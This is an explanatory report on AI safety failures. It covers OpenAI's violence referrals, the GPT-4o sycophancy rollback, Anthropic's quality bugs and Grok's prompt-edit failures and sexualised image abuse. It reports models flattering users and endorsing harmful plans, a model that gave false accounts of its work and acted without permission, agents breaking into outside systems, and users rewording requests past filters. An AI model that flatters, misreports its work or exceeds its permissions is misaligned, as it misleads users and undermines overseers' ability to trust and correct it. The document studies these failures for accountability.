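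Public pressure now favours more referrals. A company's failure to report a killer becomes known around the world and leads to lawsuits, but the public rarely hears when a company reports a harmless person. This gives OpenAI a reason to lower its threshold further than the evidence justifies, so figures on the outcomes of referrals are especially valuable. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans.

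### Users in crisis

OpenAI treats suicidal users differently from users who threaten others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* explained in 2025 that OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to help people hurt themselves, but to acknowledge their feelings and steer them towards help. Conversations about harming others go to human reviewers, who can contact the police. The April 2026 policy keeps this division, since its threshold for telling the police covers only harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT offers local crisis services, encourages contact with a professional or a trusted person, and in the most serious cases tells the user to seek emergency help.

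Scale helps explain the difference. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week. Reviewing each person for five minutes would take about 2,500 full-time reviewers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made about 15 police referrals a week.

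These rough estimates come from automated detection rather than diagnoses, and they do not cover threats to other people. OpenAI also had 170 clinicians help write model responses for possible mental health emergencies. It reported 39% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, according to the blog jitendra.co. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which are probably common among people who rely on the chatbot for support.

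OpenAI can also warn parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. These parents can't read the conversations, but they may receive an alert if automated systems and human reviewers detect acute distress. Since July 2026, they also receive one if OpenAI closes the teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. In June 2025, such an alert might have been a less drastic alternative to a police visit, but only if Van Rootselaar and a parent had linked their accounts.

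The alerts performed badly in an outside test. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts on the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI launched in August 2026. No alert reached a parent within an hour, even after explicit statements of crisis, and detection in three categories of severe harm fell short of the testers' 95% benchmark, according to Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?*. Human review before each alert may explain part of the delay. The review spares families false alarms, but an hour can be too long to wait in a suicidal crisis.

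On 30 October, OpenAI announced further measures for users who seem fixated on violence. ChatGPT will be able to end their chats automatically, and OpenAI may pause an account if this happens repeatedly. The company is also limiting what ChatGPT tells anyone about past mass attacks and what it tells teenagers about weapons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement does not define the warning signs that trigger stricter treatment. Ending a chat prevents the model from reinforcing a fixation, but like a ban, it also cuts off a conversation that might have calmed the user or revealed more about the danger.

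### What the lawsuits allege

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more at the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). They mainly claim that the company should have told the police when it closed the account. British Columbia filed its own suit later that month in a federal court in California. To win on this point, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn someone and that a warning would have made a difference. The new threshold may help them persuade a jury that the old one was too strict, but a company can improve a rule without having been negligent under the earlier one.

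Other suits concern how ChatGPT responded to people in distress. In 2025 a suit accused OpenAI of contributing to the suicide of a 16-year-old in the United States, and more families have sued since. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a California court has coordinated several of the mental-health cases into a single proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they intended to file more. OpenAI disputes the families' allegations and says it has kept strengthening its safeguards, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

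Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over risks to minors, and OpenAI responded that its protections lead the industry. The attorneys general of eight other states sued the company in October. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. They blame the product's design as well as its monitoring. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, which causes it to reinforce delusions and help people plan violence.

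## Faulty updates at OpenAI and Anthropic: rollback and post-mortem

In April 2025, months before the first of these lawsuits, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it agreed with users too readily. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, where a model's answers please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The faulty version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

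Classifiers and account bans were no help, because no user had broken a rule. OpenAI had to replace the model itself.

### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

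By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt that night, which reduced the problem quickly because it required no retraining. (Such edits have risks too, and some failures of xAI's chatbot Grok began with one.) On Monday they started restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable, and by late Tuesday every user had the older model.

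OpenAI published a short post-mortem that day, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed the fault on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found it "relatively thin", but compared OpenAI's longer account of 2 May to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

### How agreeable answers came to score higher

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

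Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer as

score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval,

where *w* is the weight on signals that favour agreeable answers. A candid answer about the cereal cafe has a quality of 0.9 and an approval of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below about 0.43. Now suppose that each of three changes raises *w* by 0.15. Any one of them alone leaves the candid answer well ahead, but all three bring *w* to 0.45, and the flattering answer wins by 0.735 to 0.72.

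### The checks the update passed

OpenAI's offline tests, which run before any user sees a model, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. It tested for hallucination and deception too, but mostly to track progress.

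OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to report that several candidates had reached this stage and one, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

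The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In its post-mortem, however, OpenAI says that sycophancy in GPT-4o had been discussed earlier but that testers did not explicitly flag it this time, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, testers were uneasy, and OpenAI launched anyway because the users in the trial liked the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

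A sycophancy test might have settled the argument. In a simple version, researchers ask the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree with the user. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, although its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

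Monitoring after launch would probably not have revealed the problem either, because OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### Why approval can rise while behaviour gets worse

A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer at the time, but the user may not discover that the advice was bad until weeks later. Averages can also hide the harm, because agreement is dangerous in only a small share of conversations. In the following hypothetical trial of 100,000 conversations, 2,000 involve a user who needs the model to disagree, such as someone who plans to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

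| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval in 98,000 everyday conversations | 70% | 73% |
| Approval in 2,000 conversations where the user needs disagreement | 40% | 60% |
| Approval overall | 69.4% | 72.7% |
| Conversations in which the model endorses a harmful plan | 100 | 600 |

Approval rises in both groups, because people who want to stop their medicine like being told they are right, but harmful endorsements increase sixfold. Even if all 2,000 of those users had disliked the new version, overall approval would still have risen to 71.5%. A company that looks only at average approval would launch the new version in either case.

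Daily return has a similar weakness as a measure, since people may come back because a product is useful or because they depend on it. Before the April update, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so this isn't evidence that heavy use caused the harm, but it is a reason not to treat frequent use as proof that a model is good for people.

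### A rollback to another sycophantic version

The restored model, a version released in late March and known internally as GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, although OpenAI described it as more balanced. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

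HH was the default for only about four days before OpenAI withdrew it, while other versions of GPT-4o remained the default until August. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, three of whom died. These cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, but HH was in use too briefly to account for most of them. If ChatGPT did contribute, the versions OpenAI kept in service probably contributed more than HH did.

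GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

### OpenAI's new release rules

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates.

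| Subject | Practice in April 2025 | Promise in May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception, hallucination, reliability and personality | Tests mostly tracked progress | Problems can block a launch, even without precise measurements |
| Sycophancy | No test in the launch process | A test in the launch process |
| Expert testers | Good metrics could outweigh their doubts | Their judgment counts for more in the final decision |
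| Trials with users | A/B test on a small share of users | In some cases, an extra "alpha" phase for volunteers who give direct feedback |
| Announcements | No proactive announcement of updates it considered subtle | Announcement of every update, with its known limitations |

The commitment to block a launch on testers' judgment alone addresses the April mistake most directly. It is also the hardest to verify, because OpenAI set no threshold for how worried the testers must be, and outsiders seldom learn when the company overrules a warning. The sycophancy test is easier to verify but covers only a known fault. OpenAI has since added tests built from past conversations, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

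### How a staged release works

Software companies often release an update in stages so that a fault reaches few people before someone notices it. Engineers first send a small share of traffic, called the canary group, to the new version and compare it with traffic still on the old version, using measures such as error rates, complaints and test scores. If the new version does well, they increase its share in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10% and then to everyone, and wait at each step for problems that take longer to appear.

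They also agree on stop conditions in advance, such as halting the rollout if complaints rise by 10%, because people who have worked on an update for months are tempted to explain away bad results. They keep the old version ready to run, so rolling back mostly means redirecting traffic.

A stop condition works only for something the company measures. OpenAI compared the update with the old version in a trial, but it measured approval and use, both of which favoured the sycophantic model. If OpenAI had set a stop condition on the share of bad plans the model endorsed, the trial might have ended differently. After the trial, OpenAI expanded the update from the first general users to all of them in about a day, which left little time to learn from early complaints.

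### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

Anthropic also deploys changes to canary groups first, but in August and September 2025 three bugs got through and made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic had relied on tests before release, trials on a small group and staff spot checks, the same methods that had failed at OpenAI. The bugs affected quality rather than safety, but checks that missed garbled answers for weeks could also miss a harmful change in behaviour.

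Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three bugs to the infrastructure that runs Claude on three kinds of chips, rather than to a change in the model.

| Bug | What it did | Extent | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | Sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September |
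| Output corruption | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Some answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no percentage given | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some answers from Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no percentage given | 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

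The routing error became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was far lower, because each person sends many messages. After one request went to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went to the same server, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

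An attempted repair exposed the compiler bug. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. They later found that some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, which could give different results for the most probable token. In August 2025 they corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut occasionally gave completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chip was processing together, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. Anthropic switched to an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

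### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late that month because the first reports looked like normal variation in feedback. A small fault is hard to detect from user feedback. Suppose users mark 5% of normal answers as bad, but 25% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises to only 5.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level, engineers would need about 300,000 rated answers from each of two groups. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the rate rises to 8.2%, and about 1,000 rated answers from each group are enough.

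Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong word may still reach the right answer and get full marks on a test that scores only the final answer. Scores also varied randomly from run to run, which made a small real drop hard to distinguish from chance.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting when Anthropic's engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The engineers often couldn't examine the failed answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

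Anthropic informed users about the bugs piecemeal. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, described two bugs as resolved. Three days later the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

Anthropic then promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which could catch routing errors that pre-release tests would miss. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. To deal with the privacy problem, it planned tools for investigating user reports without giving engineers wider access to conversations.

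### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It covers a decline in quality that users noticed in March and April 2026 and traces it to three faults, this time in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, so the company knew about the decline but misjudged what users would prefer. It told users how to change the setting, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

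A change on 26 March was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude continued working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated changes hid the symptoms from the engineers, who took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

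On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing before the change had shown no harm. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the line on 20 April.

Anthropic seems to have kept its 2025 promises for the servers that run the model, but not for Claude Code. It could quickly rule out a server fault, which fits its promise of better monitoring, although it did not say that the new evaluations were the reason. It had not extended equally sensitive checks to Claude Code. Early complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and Anthropic's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problem.

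Users were angrier this time. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were based on real problems. Anthropic had written in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The change in reasoning effort did not strictly contradict this, since Anthropic said it was meant to shorten users' waits, but users who had noticed worse answers for a month might not care about the distinction.

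Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model. It will roll out changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, with soak periods in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more people. More employees will use the public version of Claude Code, so that they encounter the same bugs as the public.

### Whether OpenAI's promises held

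Another, much less serious problem with a reward signal gave OpenAI's models a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers for users who had not chosen that personality.

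OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal from training. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. A rollback would not have solved this, because it changes only the model in use, not the next one in training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which supports the promise to take hands-on testing more seriously.

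OpenAI has also continued to release models that are worse in some respects. In January 2026, Altman admitted that the company had "screwed up" the writing quality of GPT-5.2, which he attributed to a decision to concentrate on reasoning and coding (Arora, 2026, *How OpenAI ‘screwed up’ ChatGPT 5.2 writing quality, according to Sam Altman*). Poor prose is not a safety problem, but the example shows that a regression can still reach users when OpenAI prioritizes other improvements.

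OpenAI still faced commercial pressure to please users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A memo linked to the warning set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The best evidence that OpenAI changed its rules came in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of whether it followed people's instructions and intended goals. It sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) notes that the model was also less prone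 to laziness. OpenAI therefore gave up an improvement by holding it back. In April 2025, OpenAI had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress.

Intense scrutiny over OpenAI agents that had broken into outside systems may also have influenced the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The model failed OpenAI's existing tests, whereas the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 had passed its tests and worried only testers who had talked to it. The cancellation therefore shows that OpenAI will now block a model for measured deception, but not that it would block one on testers' unease alone.

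## Grok: repeated failures on a social network

A company can change how a chatbot behaves by editing its system prompt, without changing the model itself. An edit takes minutes, and staff can easily skip the tests they would run on a new model. In 2025, changed instructions caused two public failures of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. A third failure, which began that December, came from an image-editing feature.

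Grok has its own account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone can mention the account under somebody else's post, and Grok answers there in public. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025, starting on the day Grok joined X in this form. Several people often take part in one exchange. In a thread from the dataset *@GrokSet* (2026), one user posts a clip titled "Hitler's Opinion on Women", another asks whether the translation is accurate, and Grok replies that it is.

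When Grok gives a bad answer on X, it reaches everyone who sees the thread, sometimes including the person it is about, whereas a bad answer from ChatGPT usually reaches one person, who can ignore it. Grok's input also includes the post it is replying to, even when that post is abusive.

### May 2025: an unauthorised edit

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's account on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not say when the problem was fixed. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI also did not disclose who had made the change or how.

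Days later, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI did not say whether the same edit was responsible.

xAI did admit that the person had got around its existing review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems had missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

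### July 2025: sixteen hours of antisemitic replies

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that prepares posts for Grok and accidentally brought back old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's staff noticed the replies the next morning. They disabled the chatbot on X after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m., so at least three hours passed between the first internal alarm and the shutdown, although switching off replies is about the simplest correction available.

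The post-mortem of 12 July was much more specific than the statement in May. xAI's engineers had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. Willison (2025) quotes the lines they blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to keep its reply engaging. Because the site has plenty of hateful posts, an instruction to match their tone will sometimes produce hateful replies.

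Musk gave different explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. Three days later, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. These accounts are compatible, since the old lines may have drawn out something Grok had learned in training. But if Musk was right about the model, deleting the lines removed the trigger and not what Grok had learned. xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

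### Controlling changes to a prompt

Software companies use change control, a fixed procedure that every change must pass, to stop one person's edit from reaching all users. For a system prompt, an engineer could propose the new wording, and the software would accept it only after a second person approved it. An automated test would run the same questions through the model with the old and new prompts and compare the answers. The change would then go through a staged release.

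A modest test would probably have exposed the May edit. If a new prompt makes a chatbot raise an irrelevant topic in 1% of its replies, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent test questions is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 300 questions. The July instructions would have been harder to catch, because harmless questions might have received harmless answers. The test set would have needed hostile posts like those Grok meets on X.

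The July failure also shows that reviewing the prompt file is not enough. The model receives text that software assembles from several parts, and in July one of those parts was obsolete. To catch this, engineers would have needed to log the assembled text and compare it with the version they had approved. Publishing the prompt on GitHub has the same limitation, because outsiders cannot see instructions that other code adds later.

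Strict review slows down prompt edits, which are one of the fastest ways to contain a fault, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update. A company can still act quickly by letting the on-call engineer restore any previously approved prompt without asking anyone.

### December 2025: undressing people on request

The third failure had a long public history. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes from images in public replies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites the report. In August xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's own site. On 29 December it launched a feature on X that let users alter posted photos with a short request, such as "put her in a bikini".

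Use rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to a Peryton Intelligence analysis cited in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. By then, Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently breaking xAI's own rules, and the French government had called some of its output "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026).

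Musk first responded publicly on 3 January, saying that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. This failure lasted 16 days from launch to ban, compared with 16 hours for the one in July.

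Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's growth and features. X's head of product had written on 6 January that the site had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. The company therefore had a commercial reason to respond slowly, whether or not this influenced its decisions.

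The restrictions had an effect on X. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The problem persisted on Grok's separate app and website. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January, and that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, has since said that xAI also blocked revealing images of real people on the standalone service in January. But Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when testers said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

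### How many images there were

xAI and X did not answer questions from the New York Times, so the available figures come from outsiders. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. They had one AI model pick out images of women and another judge whether these were sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

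The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023, classified a random sample of 20,000 images with AI assistance. A third count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), was made for AI Forensics and covers an earlier week. It relies on a Google model, with a manual check of 100 images.

| Count | Period | Images examined | Sexualised or minimal attire | Apparent minors |
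| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | At least 41%, or 1.8 million (women only) | No figure |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65%, or 3.0 million (anyone) | 101 sexualised, or about 23,000 in total |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% | 30 in minimal attire |

CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so the sampling error on its estimate of 3.0 million is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for mistakes by the AI tools, and people also find it hard to judge whether someone in a picture is 17 or 19. Bouchaud's rate for minors was less than a third of CCDH's, though the dates and criteria differed.

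CCDH's definitions matter more to its estimate than its sampling does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted photorealistic people in swimwear or underwear without looking at the requests. Its total therefore includes people Grok invented from a text description and any real people who asked for the pictures themselves. The Guardian reported on a Trinity College Dublin researcher's sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors. The sample is small, but it makes it unlikely that most of the estimated 3 million images were harmless.

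X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on the platform, and some that X had taken down could still be opened at their direct web addresses.

### Safeguards for generated images

None of this required a jailbreak. Grok complied with plain requests, including one to pose a teenage girl sexually, which suggests little effective filtering of requests.

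An image generator can check the prompt, the photo a user wants to alter and the finished picture. Checking only the prompt would fail quickly, because users on X were coaching one another on how to phrase their requests. A classifier that examines the finished picture is harder to evade by rewording the prompt. Checking a picture is also easier than screening a chatbot's text as it appears, because nobody sees the picture until the system posts it.

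The main defence against abuse images described in X's risk reports was hash matching, which detects copies of known images and so cannot catch one that Grok has just generated.

No classifier can tell from a photo whether the person in it has agreed to the edit. X could have let only the account that posted a photo ask Grok to alter the people in it. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to somebody else's post, so this rule would probably have stopped most of the abuse. It would also have blocked many harmless jokes, and it would not have protected someone whose photo was uploaded by the abuser. X instead banned a category of picture. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

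Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture, and its output then rose about fourteenfold. That increase should have triggered an alarm even without an image classifier.

### Whether the earlier promises could have helped

| Promise of May 2025 | Antisemitic replies, July 2025 | Sexualised images, from December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the system prompts | Little help, because other code added the harmful lines | Little help, because the danger was in what the feature allowed |
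| Review every prompt change | Could have helped if it covered all text reaching the model | Little help without a safety review of new features |
| Monitor around the clock | Should have shortened the failure | Could have detected the abuse, but managers still had to act |

The first two promises were aimed at employees who break the rules, but the July fault came from a software update, and the image feature was a product that xAI meant to launch. The promise of monitoring applied most widely and is the hardest to reconcile with what followed. In July, the update ran overnight before anyone began to investigate. In January, people around the world were discussing the images for more than a week before X even partly restricted them.

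Staffing may partly explain these failures. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents obtained by the Washington Post and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). A team that small could not cover every hour of the week, though xAI may have counted its monitoring staff separately.

xAI has made some commitments that it can be held to. It signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and AI Forensics points out that this commits it to identify risks that include child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. X also states that its rules apply to AI-generated content like any other, and that it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation.

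X's paperwork is weaker. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under EU law assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X's January statements announced restrictions without explaining why the feature had launched without them, and xAI has not published the recall or false positive rate of its image filters. Outside checks are difficult too. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, and that they are a problem on the site well beyond Grok.

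### What regulators have done

Governments in Asia acted fastest. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 12 January 2026, two days before X banned revealing images. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, India demanded that X remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and report on Grok's technology and governance.

In Britain, Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records that on 14 October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content after X fixed a gap in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. At that point Ofcom was still gathering evidence, had issued no provisional finding and planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up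 to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation.

Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because the UK's Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. It instead negotiated with the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, which stopped UK users from viewing or making pornographic images with standalone Grok and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots.

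The EU had the same difficulty with Grok's app and website, which its Digital Services Act did not cover when the images spread. On 8 January, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January, it opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions and submitted a report before deploying them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case was undecided in early December. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other breaches, including its blue checkmarks, and X is contesting it with the US Justice Department's support, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

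California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. According to Vergnolle, private plaintiffs have also accused xAI in court of lacking industry-standard guardrails and of training Grok on child abuse material. The first allegation would be easier to prove if the industry had a written standard.

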